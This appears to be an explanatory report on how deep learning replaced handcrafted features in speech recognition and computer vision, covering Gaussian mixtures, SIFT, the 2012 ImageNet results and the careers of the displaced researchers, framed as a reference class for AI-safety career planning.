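# What happened to researchers in vision, speech and language when deep learning replaced their methods

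## What feature engineering was and what replaced it

Feature engineering is the work of deciding by hand which measurements of an image, a sound or a text a computer should use to recognise what is in it. Until about 2010 it filled much of researchers' working lives in speech recognition, computer vision (getting computers to interpret images), machine translation and language processing. Deep learning instead trains the many layers of a neural network together on examples, and the network learns its own measurements. Between roughly 2009 and 2023, it replaced feature engineering as the standard method in all four fields, and the skills specific to feature engineering lost their value. This happened in less time than a career lasts, so the people who had built the old methods had to do something else.

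This record is useful to people planning careers in AI safety. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, also spend years learning particular techniques. Those techniques could become worthless if companies change how they build AI, or if AI systems do the research themselves. The earlier displacements offer a reference class, a set of past cases for estimating how a new one will turn out, though how well they fit alignment work is an open question. Drawing lessons from them also risks survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by those who remained visible, because most of the interviews and memoirs come from researchers who adapted well.

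### A recogniser built by hand

The textbook example of feature engineering, from *Pattern Classification* (Duda, Hart and Stork, 2001), is a machine that tells salmon from sea bass. A camera photographs each fish and a program removes the background, leaving a grid of brightness values. It is hard to tell the species from any single value, so the designer looks for measurements that might separate the two. Sea bass might tend to be longer than salmon, so the designer writes a program to measure length and plots the results for some fish of known species. The two groups overlap, so any cut-off will misclassify some fish, and the designer can only choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes. The designer tries lightness next, but the groups overlap there too. Lightness and width together work better than lightness alone, though still not perfectly.

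Length, lightness and width are handcrafted features: measurements that a person designed and that a learning program then takes as input. The learning program, called a classifier, has a comparatively small job. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum,

score = w₁ × lightness + w₂ × width + b,

and answers "sea bass" if the score is above zero and "salmon" otherwise. Training consists of finding values of w₁, w₂ and b that produce few mistakes on the labelled fish. The designer then tries the system on fish kept out of the training, counts the errors, and if there are too many goes back and chooses other features. When several laboratories use the same fish and the same way of counting errors, they have a benchmark, a shared dataset and score by which they can rank competing methods.

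Most of the skill lay in choosing the features. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues wrote in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) that, in the usual design, the feature extractor contained most of the prior knowledge and took most of the design effort, and designers had to rebuild it for each new problem. They noted that much of the field's literature was devoted to comparing feature sets for particular tasks. A newcomer could not learn in a few months which measurements worked on handwriting and why the obvious ones failed.

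The same paper reports how much one such piece of knowledge reduced errors. A linear classifier given the raw pixels of handwritten digits got 12% of the test digits wrong. People's handwriting slants by different amounts, and the slant has nothing to do with which digit is written. A short program that finds each digit's main axis and shears the image until that axis is upright reduced the error to 8.4%. LeNet-5, a neural network that learned its own features, got 0.95% wrong without having the slant removed.

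That comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage. LeCun and colleagues concentrated on methods that work directly on the image and left out most systems with elaborate handcrafted features, so a good feature engineer could have done far better than 8.4% in 1998. The network also relied on human knowledge. LeNet-5's designers built into its structure the fact that a shape stays the same when it shifts across the picture. When they added 540,000 training digits that they had artificially shifted, stretched and slanted, the error fell again, to 0.8%. Knowing that handwriting leans was still useful, but they now used that knowledge to make training data instead of features.

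### Networks that learn their features

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the outputs of the layer below, much as the fish classifier does, then applies a nonlinear function to z and passes on the result. The most popular such function by 2015 was max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This step lets later layers build on earlier ones, because without it the whole stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. In a network trained on photographs, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explained in a review for *Nature*, the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and the third may assemble those into parts of familiar objects. Together these features make up a learned representation, an internal description of the data that the network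 develops during training rather than one an engineer designs. The review illustrates the need for one with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, so a weighted sum of raw pixels cannot tell the two animals apart.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example and produces scores, and a formula turns the gap between those scores and the right answer into a single number, the error E. For each weight w, calculus gives the gradient ∂E/∂w, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

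w ← w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. If the gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02. The program repeats this over small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. Gradients are hardest to get for weights deep inside the network. A procedure called backpropagation computes them by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. Several groups had discovered it independently by the 1980s. In the late 1990s, though, many researchers believed that such training would get stuck at poor settings of the weights that no small change could improve. That fear proved mostly groundless for large networks, but LeCun and colleagues recalled in 2015 that researchers in vision and speech had ignored the method for years.

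Computing power was the other obstacle. An ordinary processor is good at long sequences of varied instructions, but training a network is mostly matrix multiplication, which applies the same simple operation to many numbers at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers had developed for video games and film, are suited to that work. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, cut the training of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The earlier networks of the same type that they listed had fewer than four million weights. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, reports that a Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for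 cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines, not because it is the better idea. If that is right, researchers who chose other methods in 1998 or 2005 were making a reasonable bet given the computers they had. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about the present, since chip makers now tune their products to Transformers, the network design behind today's language models.

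### The four displacements

- Speech recognition, from 2009. Networks began to match short slices of sound to the sounds of speech more accurately than the older statistical models. By 2012 many of the major speech groups were developing their own versions, and Android phones were running them.
- Image recognition, from 2012. AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won the field's best-known contest by a wide margin.
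- Machine translation, from 2014. Networks that read a whole sentence and then write out its translation began to rival phrase-based translation, which joins phrase pairs counted in translated texts and ranks the results with weighted scores.
- Language tasks, from 2018 to 2023. Google's BERT, and then large language models such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT, took over question answering, summarising and other jobs that had each had their own systems and specialists.

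The starting dates mark when the new method first did well, not when the last laboratory gave up the old one.

### Why the scores were hard to argue with

Most sciences drop a method slowly, because reviewers and readers weigh accuracy against simplicity, cost and explanatory power, and take years to agree. According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), AI research had worked this way too, but badly, until an American funding agency stepped in. They interviewed 45 people from government, companies and universities, and traced five families of methods through 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

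In 1985 DARPA, which funds research for the US military, had little money for speech recognition and good reason to distrust the field's promises. Allen Sears, a program manager, proposed a competition. Teams would build systems to transcribe speech, DARPA would score them on recordings they had not been given before, and the winner would get the grant, on condition that everyone shared their methods. One speech researcher complained that the new regime was "like being in first grade again". The first contest, in 1987, set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a hidden Markov model (HMM) from the company BBN. An HMM is a probabilistic model of a sequence, used in speech recognition to track which sound is being spoken at each moment. Linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams were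 invited.

The speech researchers whom deep learning displaced after 2009 owed their position to a benchmark contest in which they or their teachers had beaten the researchers who built rule-based systems. That made it hard for them to call the same kind of contest unfair when they lost.

Neural networks overtook older methods in speech, vision and translation within about five years, which is hard to attribute to a quirk in any one dataset. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test of whether results on the image benchmark ImageNet depend on that particular dataset. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, as different from ImageNet as they could make it except in size, and trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch. The networks ranked in the same order on both datasets, although accuracy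 figures in general do not carry over from one dataset to another. Because the test compared networks only with each other, it is only indirect evidence about how they compare with handcrafted features.

The scores gave researchers little warning. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton course that treated neural networks as a backwater. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by finding the boundary with the widest gap between them, won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011. A vision researcher who looked at the results in late 2011 had no obvious reason to retrain. One reader, who had worked for more than thirty years in symbolic AI, which is based on rules and logic, commented on the article that they had never thought neural networks could do more than recognise characters.

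Once the lead changed, researchers were under strong pressure to adopt the new leading method. By then a record score was close to a requirement for publishing at the main conferences; *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning. Koch and Peterson argue that it makes slightly improving the leading method the safest career choice. Their counts fit this argument. Papers on deep learning rise sharply from 2013, while papers on the rival families stay level and so shrink as a share of a fast-growing field. A later version of the work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where large networks excelled, and the networks were too opaque to judge easily in other ways. Qualities such as needing little data or being easy to explain dropped out of the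 comparison. Tables of accuracies largely replaced plots of accuracy against the number of training examples.

Because these counts are of papers rather than people, a level line for support vector machines could equally mean that the same researchers carried on as before or that most of them left and students took their place. The interviews can't show which happened, because the interviewees were mostly program managers, research leaders and well-known academics, and Koch and Peterson did not set out to find people who quit research in 2014.

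A benchmark also probably could not settle a dispute so cleanly today. Language models train on so much of the internet that a high score may reflect test questions, or close variants, in the training data. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks model builders choose to highlight now serve more to position models in the market than to measure them.

### What researchers had to lose, and where they could go

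When a new method replaces an old one, researchers' knowledge of the old method loses its value first. How much value their other knowledge, skills and connections keep varies from field to field. Someone who spent the 1990s on handwriting, for example, knows how to write and tune the slant-correcting program and others like it, which is knowledge of a method. They also know the problem itself, including that handwriting leans and that digits from high-school students are harder to read than digits from Census Bureau staff, a difference that LeCun and colleagues had to correct for when they put their dataset together in the 1990s. They have general skills in mathematics and engineering, such as probability, optimisation, writing fast code and running clean experiments. They also have a reputation and contacts, including a permanent post, former students, and people in companies who will answer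 an email.

Retraining here means learning the new methods and doing research with them. Moving means changing employer or problem, such as leaving a university for a company or switching from speech to another kind of data. Exit means ceasing to do research. Retraining and moving often overlap, since someone who learns neural networks to get a job at Google has done both. Exit is the hardest to observe, because someone whose publications stop in 2015 may have left research or may still be doing it at a company that doesn't publish its results.

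## Speech recognition researchers and the end of Gaussian mixtures

Speech recognition was the first of the four fields to switch to deep learning, and the switch came in two stages. From about 2009, neural networks replaced the Gaussian mixture models (GMMs), the component of the standard recogniser that scored how well a slice of sound matched each speech sound, and left the other components in place. Later, end-to-end models, single networks that go from raw input to final output, made most of those other components unnecessary. Researchers who had built their careers on mixtures could still use most of their knowledge after the first change, but the second made much of that remaining knowledge obsolete.

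### How a mixture recogniser worked

*Twenty-Five Years of Evolution in Speech and Language Processing* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical recogniser of 1998 as having a feature extractor, an acoustic model, a language model, a search program and methods for adapting to a new speaker. Many people already considered speech recognition largely solved, and this basic design remained standard until about 2010.

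The feature extractor took a window of about 25 milliseconds of sound every 10 milliseconds and described each one with a short list of numbers called a frame. In the 1970s, those numbers were typically the strength of the sound at a set of frequencies (Huang, Baker and Reddy, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, 2014). In later systems, engineers converted them into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) to suit the classifier's Gaussian mixtures. Strengths at neighbouring frequencies rise and fall together, so modelling them takes a huge number of simple bell curves, whereas MFCCs are roughly independent of one another and simple bell curves fit them well. The conversion lost some of the information in the sound.

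Researchers then had to choose which sounds to model. The "t" in "stop" differs from the "t" in "water", so recognisers modelled each phone (a basic speech sound) separately for every pair of neighbours it could have. A phone with its neighbours is called a triphone, and each triphone had three successive states in the hidden Markov model (HMM), roughly its beginning, middle and end. With 40 phones, that makes 64,000 triphones and 192,000 states, most of them too rare to learn from any collection of recordings. A decision tree grouped states that sounded alike so that they could share one model. These are called tied states, and choosing the groups well took skill.

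Each tied state s had a mixture, a sum of bell curves that gave a score to a frame x:

p(x | s) = c₁ N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + c₂ N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + … + c₄₀ N(x; μ₄₀, σ₄₀²)

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre μ and width σ, and the weights c add up to one. The formula has 40 curves because a system for Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations, used 40 for each of its 9,304 tied states. Every curve needed a centre and a width for each of 39 features, plus a weight, so about 29.4 million numbers had to be estimated from recordings.

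The search program, or decoder, then looked for the word sequence W that made the following product as large as possible, where X stands for all the frames in the utterance:

p(X | W) × P(W)

The mixtures and the HMM supplied p(X | W), and the language model supplied P(W), the probability of the words themselves, mostly from counts of short word sequences. There were too many possible sentences to score, so the decoder had to drop unpromising ones early without losing the right one, which was hard to engineer. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, took 15 years to develop. Huang and colleagues, one of whom led the project, attribute its success to a better trade-off between cost and performance rather than to lower error rates.

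Specialists spent much of their time refining these parts. Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) rescales a speaker's frequencies so that people with long and short vocal tracts produce similar features. Heteroscedastic linear discriminant analysis (HLDA) finds the combinations of features that best separate the states, and in the Switchboard system it reduced 52 numbers per frame to 39. Boosted MMI, which Daniel Povey, Brian Kingsbury and others published in 2008, adjusts the bell curves to favour the correct transcription over competing ones.

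### Networks in place of mixtures

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The groups' systems kept the tied states, the HMM, the language model and the decoder, but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network.

The network typically read about 11 neighbouring frames and gave a probability for every tied state, P(s | x). The HMM needed the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, which Bayes's rule provides:

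p(x | s) = P(s | x) × p(x) / P(s)

Since p(x) is the same for every state, it can't affect which words the decoder chooses. The decoder therefore leaves it out and scores each state by dividing the network's output by the fraction of frames that state fills. If the network gives 0.4 to silence, which fills 20% of all frames, and 0.02 to a consonant state that fills 0.04% of them, silence scores 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and the consonant scores 0.02 / 0.0004 = 50. The decoder treats the sound as much stronger evidence for the consonant.

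To train the network, the groups needed to know the correct state for every frame, but nobody could label hundreds of hours of speech by hand at 100 frames a second. Instead, they used a mixture recogniser to match each frame of transcribed recordings to a state, a procedure called forced alignment. A team therefore needed a mixture system before it could train a network, and it needed a good one, because in Microsoft's experiments more accurate aligning systems led to more accurate networks.

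On Switchboard, with 309 hours of training speech, the Gaussian mixtures had a word error rate of 27.4% and the best deep network had 18.5%. A mixture system needed 2,000 hours of speech, adaptation to each speaker and several passes over each recording to reach 18.6%. The 309-hour mixture system was a credible baseline, since Microsoft's researchers had tuned it with boosted MMI.

The same experiments help to explain why people had given up on neural networks earlier. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the mixtures. The rate fell to 25.7% when the network's input also included the five frames on either side. A network with seven hidden layers and the same total number of weights, about 45 million, got 19.6%, and an updated alignment lowered that by another point. So it was reasonable for a researcher who had tried a one-layer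 network on single frames to dismiss it based on the result.

Elsewhere the gains varied widely. The figures below are word error rates, except for Bing's, which are the share of sentences with an error.

| Task | Training speech for the network | Mixtures | Deep network | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% (with much more speech) | 12.3% | 23% |
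| Bing voice search | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast News | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The two smallest gains came on the tasks where the mixture system had the full set of speaker adaptation techniques. The Switchboard mixtures in the table had no speaker adaptation, so a mixture specialist could probably have narrowed the large gap there by adding it. The tasks also differed in amount of data and recording quality, so the table can't isolate the effect of speaker adaptation.

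In 2012 speech researchers could get the improvement from deep networks without giving up mixtures. IBM's researchers trained a deep network on Broadcast News, compressed its outputs to 40 numbers per frame and gave those to a mixture system as features. The word error rate was 17.5%, the same as when the network replaced the mixtures. With 430 hours of speech, the error rate was 16.0% for mixtures alone, 15.5% for mixtures with network features and 15.0% when the outputs of the two systems were combined. Given these results, researchers could reasonably have expected to keep using mixtures and networks together for years.

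Microsoft Research (2013) gave a simpler account in a slide presentation, which said that the research community had made no improvement for more than ten years before Microsoft cut the error rate from about 23% to below 15%. This seems unfair to the mixture specialists. The starting figure is close to the 23.6% that mixtures scored on another Switchboard test set with 309 hours of training speech, and the 2,000-hour mixture system had already reached 17.1% on that set. Microsoft's first product with the new method also improved by less than the benchmark results might suggest. In *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, a post on the company's research site, Knies reported that it made 10 to 20 percent fewer errors and used about 30 percent less processing time.

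### Which skills kept their value

State tying became more important. The networks of the early 1990s mostly predicted plain phones, with 100 to 200 outputs. On the Bing task, Dong Yu, George Dahl and their colleagues at Microsoft instead trained a network to predict 761 tied states, and found that this was crucial to its accuracy. Their motive was partly commercial, because Microsoft had invested heavily in decoder software that expected tied states. Decoding carried over for the same reason. Huang and colleagues list among the combined system's advantages that researchers could use decades of earlier speech technology in it directly.

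Feature engineering gradually lost value. HLDA and VTLN helped deep networks less than shallow ones, and Hinton and colleagues suggest this is because the lower layers of a deep network learn to do similar work. On TIMIT, a small benchmark of read sentences, networks' phone error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with plain frequency strengths, which mixtures had handled badly, than with MFCCs. Microsoft's product no longer needed speaker adaptation, which had meant running a recogniser over the same file several times while it tuned itself to the voice. The YouTube and Broadcast News networks in the table, however, still took speaker-adapted features as input.

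Some of the new expertise became obsolete even faster than the old. Deep networks were hard to train from random weights, so the Toronto group first trained each layer without labels to model the layer below, a step called pretraining, and then trained the whole network on the task. Pretraining did much to revive interest in neural networks for speech, but on Switchboard it lowered the word error rate by less than one percentage point. By 2012 researchers had found that choosing the starting weights carefully gave much of the same benefit with less effort, so a speech researcher who had waited three years to learn the new methods would have had less to master.

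Engineers who could make programs run fast found new work. A mixture system can skip most of its bell curves for each frame, but a network uses nearly all its weights every time. One deep recogniser took 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech, too slow for live dictation. Storing the weights at lower precision and using special processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

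### The researchers who switched

Speech researchers had worked with neural networks long before 2009. Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan began combining them with HMMs in 1988, using the same division by state frequency as the 2012 systems. Several groups in Europe and the United States did similar work. By the end of the 1990s, most of the field was refining mixtures, and the few groups still working on networks struggled to keep up with the number of improvements. When a competition to set a standard for speech features required entrants to use mixtures, Morgan and his collaborators fed a network's outputs into the mixtures as features. This also meant they didn't have to persuade other laboratories to change their whole system. Hinton and colleagues call such features the main practical contribution of neural networks to speech recognition at that time.

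Researchers who had continued this work needed little retraining when the field returned to it. The IEEE Signal Processing Society interviewed one who had written a master's dissertation on neural networks in the 1980s, built hybrid recognisers with Morgan, and was still publishing with doctoral students after the technology had become popular. Asked what had been most surprising, the researcher mentioned how much time people still spent on detecting when someone is speaking. Experience with that problem remained useful regardless of which method was popular.

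Li Deng studied the weaknesses of neural networks for speech in the early 1990s and, like most colleagues who understood those weaknesses, moved on to other models. His models described how the tongue and lips move towards the position for each sound, and he used them to recognise words by working out which movements would have produced the recording. They were slow to run, and for years their accuracy disappointed him.

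In Deng's account of the 2009 collaboration between Microsoft and Toronto, the deep network came out of three "quick fixes" to this work. The team replaced the description of movement with a long window of frames, reversed the model so that it went from sound to label, and used Toronto's pretraining to make a deep network trainable. When Microsoft's researchers compared the two approaches on TIMIT in 2010, the network was slightly more accurate overall but made more mistakes than Deng's models on short vowels, because its long window took in too much of the neighbouring sounds. Deng's knowledge of phonetics helped to explain these errors, but companies still chose the network, which was far easier to run.

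This is a participant's history, and it gives his own collaboration and earlier models a central place. But it agrees with the other evidence that the switch happened more through people working together than through people reading results. Dahl, a student from Toronto who had experience training deep networks, came to Microsoft as an intern and worked with Yu. According to Knies, Yu presented their results on a visit to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in October 2010, Frank Seide became interested and joined in, and the two extended the method to thousands of hours of speech. Researchers at a university without such visitors would have had to work out the same tricks from papers.

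Dan Povey, who had made his name with methods for training mixtures, was starting work on a new mixture model at Microsoft in 2009, the same year that other researchers there began testing networks with Toronto. *Dan Povey's publications* lists two Microsoft technical reports from that year on subspace Gaussian mixture models, a more compact kind of mixture in which the states share most of their parameters. Papers on these models continue until 2012, when the first titles on deep learning and recurrent networks appear beside them. In 2013 he co-authored papers on feature processing for deep networks and on sequence-discriminative training, which applied the training criteria he knew from mixtures to networks.

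In a profile for Speech Technology Magazine (Martin, 2018), Povey said of the field's move to neural networks, "I was forced to adapt, even though I had a lot invested" in Gaussian mixtures. He was in a strong position as the main developer of Kaldi, a free toolkit that many laboratories used to build recognisers. He also told Martin that his graduating students were getting offers of well over twice what he had received in 2002, so companies wanted people with these skills. Povey has since changed employer for other reasons, and he counts here as someone who retrained.

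Retraining seems to have helped Povey's career. Mariani, Francopoulo and colleagues (2022), in *NLP4NLP+5*, counted papers and citations in 34 conferences and journals on speech and language. Povey was not among their 20 most cited authors in 2015 but ranked 17th in 2020, and three quarters of his citations date from 2016 to 2020. Trade magazines did not interview ordinary mixture specialists, who had no toolkit or well-known training method and may have had a harder time.

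### When the HMM went too

The HMM had handled variation in timing, such as a speaker holding a vowel for 50 milliseconds or 300. Neural networks could not replace it until they had another way to match a long series of audio frames to a short series of letters.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) provided one. The network outputs a letter or a "blank" for every frame, and a simple rule turns this into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. Six frames labelled c, c, blank, a, t, t become "cat", and so do many other sequences, such as blank, c, a, a, blank, t. The probability of a text is the sum over all the frame sequences that reduce to it:

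P(text | X) = Σ P(symbol₁ | X) × P(symbol₂ | X) × … × P(symbolₜ | X)

Training raises this sum for the correct text. Nobody has to label which frame belongs to which letter, so training doesn't need a forced alignment from an older system. Because the outputs can be letters, teams with enough data no longer need a pronunciation dictionary, which is expensive to make. Yu and colleagues point out that CTC still used concepts from HMMs, and that it took almost ten years to compete with systems that combined networks and HMMs.

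Two further designs took over the language model's work. The recurrent neural network transducer adds a second network, trained together with the first, that predicts the next symbol from the text so far. Attention models, which speech researchers borrowed from machine translation, learn which parts of the recording to use for each piece of output. This flexibility is useful in translation, where word order changes between languages, but speech comes in the same order as its transcript, and attention models sometimes made new kinds of error by jumping around in the recording. Knowledge of the problem was still useful here, because anyone who had worked with HMMs knew that a recogniser should only move forwards through the sound, as the transducer does.

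More data let researchers do without the hand-built parts. In 1998, a large system learned from a few hundred hours of speech. By 2023, 100,000 hours was not unusual, and some companies used more than a million. Researchers also learned to pretrain networks on recordings without transcripts. This second displacement was awkward for specialists because it affected state tying, alignment and pronunciation dictionaries, all of which had helped them through the first.

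Researchers who had adapted once had to adapt again if they wanted to work on the leading method, but the change was slow enough to give them plenty of warning. Povey's publications follow this pattern. In 2016 he and his colleagues published lattice-free MMI, a way to train networks on whole utterances that built on the older training criteria, and a 2018 paper applied it to end-to-end recognition. He published papers on transducers in 2022 and 2023, and one in 2024 on Zipformer, a faster network for turning sound into a learned representation. Decoding lasted longest of his older specialities, with a paper on fast decoding in 2005, several on decoders in 2021, and work on decoding for transducers in 2023.

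Hermann Ney also stayed through both changes. He headed the speech recognition group at Philips Research before becoming a professor in Aachen, and Mariani and colleagues count 45 papers by him between 2015 and 2020. In a lecture at Le Mans, he presented neural networks as part of a 40-year development of data-driven methods with common principles. That view makes sense for someone who had spent those decades on the probability theory behind recognisers, though it would be less comforting to a specialist in VTLN.

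Mixtures lasted longer in the neighbouring field of speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. According to Yu and colleagues, it was one of the last areas to give them up. For over a decade, its standard method was the i-vector, a compact description of a voice computed with the help of a mixture model. Neural networks took over only after David Snyder, Povey and others trained one on a large pool of speakers to produce a replacement, the x-vector, in work published in 2017 and 2018. A mixture specialist who moved from speech recognition to speaker recognition in 2012 could have put off learning to use neural networks for about five years.

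### Looking for those who left

All the people named so far went on doing research. Counts of authors cover more people, but they don't clearly show whether newcomers displaced established researchers. In the venues that Mariani and colleagues studied, the share of authors who had never published there before fell to about 32% in 2011, then rose to 43% in 2020. Among the 12 most productive authors over the whole period up to 2020, only two who had already been in the top 12 in 2015 were also in the top 12 for 2016 to 2020.

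But of the 13,299 people who published in 2020, 5,778 were new and about 7,500 had published before, which is more than the 6,562 who published in 2015. Some of the 7,500 had themselves started after 2015, but growth clearly explains much of the newcomers' rising share. Mariani and colleagues also mention retirement, since people who began in the 1960s had reached their seventies. The counts also combine speech with language processing, and the methods changed at different times in the two fields.

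Dropping out of the top 12 is also a poor sign that a researcher has left the field. The long-established speech researchers John Hansen, Chin-Hui Lee and Mark Gales added 55, 43 and 35 papers respectively between 2015 and 2020. Deng, who had helped bring deep networks into speech recognition, added only nine, one of the smallest increases among the leading authors.

Exits by less prominent people are hard to pick out because so many authors leave anyway. Of the roughly 67,000 authors in the collection, 55% published only one paper there. Most were probably students who took other jobs or researchers who worked mainly in another field. If a few hundred mixture specialists gave up research after 2012, they would not stand out among these tens of thousands. To detect them, one would have to calculate what share of the people who published on mixtures in, say, 2008 were still publishing in 2015,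 and compare it with the same share for people who worked on language models or decoders.

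## Computer vision researchers after AlexNet

Computer vision changed methods faster than speech recognition did. In October 2012 a neural network won by about ten percentage points in the ImageNet contest, where programs name the main object in a photograph. Within three years, some of the researchers whose entries had lost were publishing neural networks of their own. On the harder task of finding where each object is, the first big gains came from putting a neural network inside a system of older vision methods. Researchers who knew those methods therefore had an advantage for a while, as specialists in mixture models had in speech recognition.

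LeCun (2013) compared computer vision with speech recognition in a talk that July. From 2006 to 2012, the standard object recogniser had an extra stage that grouped or re-coded the handcrafted features without using labels before they reached the classifier, much as Gaussian mixtures did in speech.

### Describing an image by hand

The most widely used handcrafted feature was the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which describes small patches of a photograph so that a program can find them again in another photograph of the same thing. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, set out the method. The program first blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts neighbouring versions from each other:

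D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

Here L is the brightness at point (x, y) after a blur of width σ, and k is a constant greater than one. The program keeps a point if its D is higher or lower than that of all 26 neighbours: eight in the same image and nine each at the next finer and next coarser blur. It then discards unstable points, finds the main direction in which brightness changes around each remaining one, and rotates the patch to match. Finally, it divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strongly brightness changes in eight directions in each square, which gives 128 numbers. A 500 × 500 pixel picture yields about 2,000 of these descriptions.

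No spacing of the blur levels catches every such point, so Lowe chose the spacing by experiment. He took 32 photographs, including faces and aerial views, then rotated, shrank and stretched them, changed their brightness and added noise. Because he had made the changes himself, he knew where each point should reappear and could count how many the program found. He had designed SIFT mainly for matching views of the same object or scene, where handcrafted features lasted much longer than in recognition.

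Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which Dalal and Triggs introduced in 2005, also count directions of brightness change, using a regular grid that covers the whole object. This gives a coarse sketch of the object's outline.

A classifier needs a fixed-length list of numbers, but photographs contain different numbers of patches. One solution was to count "visual words". A clustering program sorts SIFT descriptions from many photographs into, say, 4,000 groups, and the centre of each group becomes a word. The program assigns every patch in a new photograph to its nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. Since counts ignore position, researchers also counted separately within parts of the image. One system from the University of Amsterdam used three versions of SIFT that handled colour differently, and grids of 1, 4, 9 and 16 parts (30 in all), so it described each image region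 with 3 × 4,000 × 30 = 360,000 numbers.

Fisher vectors went further than counting. They replace the words with a Gaussian mixture, the tool that speech researchers used to score sounds, and measure how the patches in one photograph differ from the typical patch near each bell curve. For curve k, with weight wₖ, centre μₖ and width σₖ, one part of the vector is

(1 / (N√wₖ)) × Σᵢ γᵢₖ (xᵢ − μₖ) / σₖ

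where xᵢ describes patch i, N is the number of patches, and γᵢₖ is the probability that patch i belongs to curve k. A second part does the same for the spread of the patches. Two dogs might have equally many fur patches near one curve, so a count would not separate them, but if one coat is coarser the averages will differ.

In the team descriptions that ImageNet (2012) published with the contest results, Oxford reported that these vectors used 1,024 curves and held about 135,000 numbers per photograph for each of two kinds of patch description. At four bytes per number, the vectors for 1.28 million training photographs would take up about 1.4 terabytes, so the team also needed a good compression method.

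Detection, which means drawing a box around each object as well as naming it, had its own specialists. Their leading method was the deformable part model, which Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan published in 2008 and which researchers later proved to be a kind of convolutional network. It has a HOG template for the whole object and finer templates for parts, such as the wheels of a bicycle:

score = whole-object match + Σᵢ maxₚ [matchᵢ(p) − costᵢ(p)]

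For each part, the program chose the position that best balanced a good match against a penalty that grew as the part moved away from its usual place. The training data had boxes around bicycles but not around their wheels, so training alternated between estimating where the parts were and adjusting the templates.

Some of the expertise was very specific. One task in the 2012 contest was to tell 120 breeds of dog apart. The University of Jena team wanted to examine the heads, because dogs' bodies bend too much. Nobody had labelled the heads, so the team's program looked for circles that might be eyes or noses and treated three circles in a triangle as a head. It found a large share of the heads but failed on dogs with dark fur.

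### The 2012 result

In the main task, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The top-five error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong. AlexNet, the Toronto team's entry, took in raw pixels and had eight layers and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five to six days on two graphics processors.

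| Team | Method | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Neural networks, some trained on extra ImageNet photographs | 15.3% |
| Toronto | Neural networks, contest photographs only | 16.4% |
| Tokyo | Fisher vectors on four kinds of feature | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors combined with HOG templates | 27.0% |
| Xerox/INRIA | Fisher vectors | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Fisher-style coding of colour features | 29.6% |
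| INRIA/Xerox, second team | Distance to each category's average Fisher vector | 34.5% |

Toronto's 16.4% error rate is the fairer one to compare with Tokyo's, since Toronto achieved it using only the photographs that every team had. Toronto still made 37% fewer errors than Tokyo. A later analysis by ImageNet found that Toronto beat Tokyo in nearly every category, so its lead did not depend on a few easy ones.

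Handcrafted methods had also stopped improving much. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the organisers' slides (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), lists the best error as 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. Tokyo finished with about 26% in 2012. Oxford had trained a separate HOG detector for each of the 1,000 categories, used it to find the object in thousands of shortlisted photographs, and trained further classifiers on the results. These steps lowered its error only from 27.3% to 27.0%. They helped more when programs also had to locate the object, lowering Oxford's error from 52.9% to 50.0%, but Toronto won that task too, with 33.5%.

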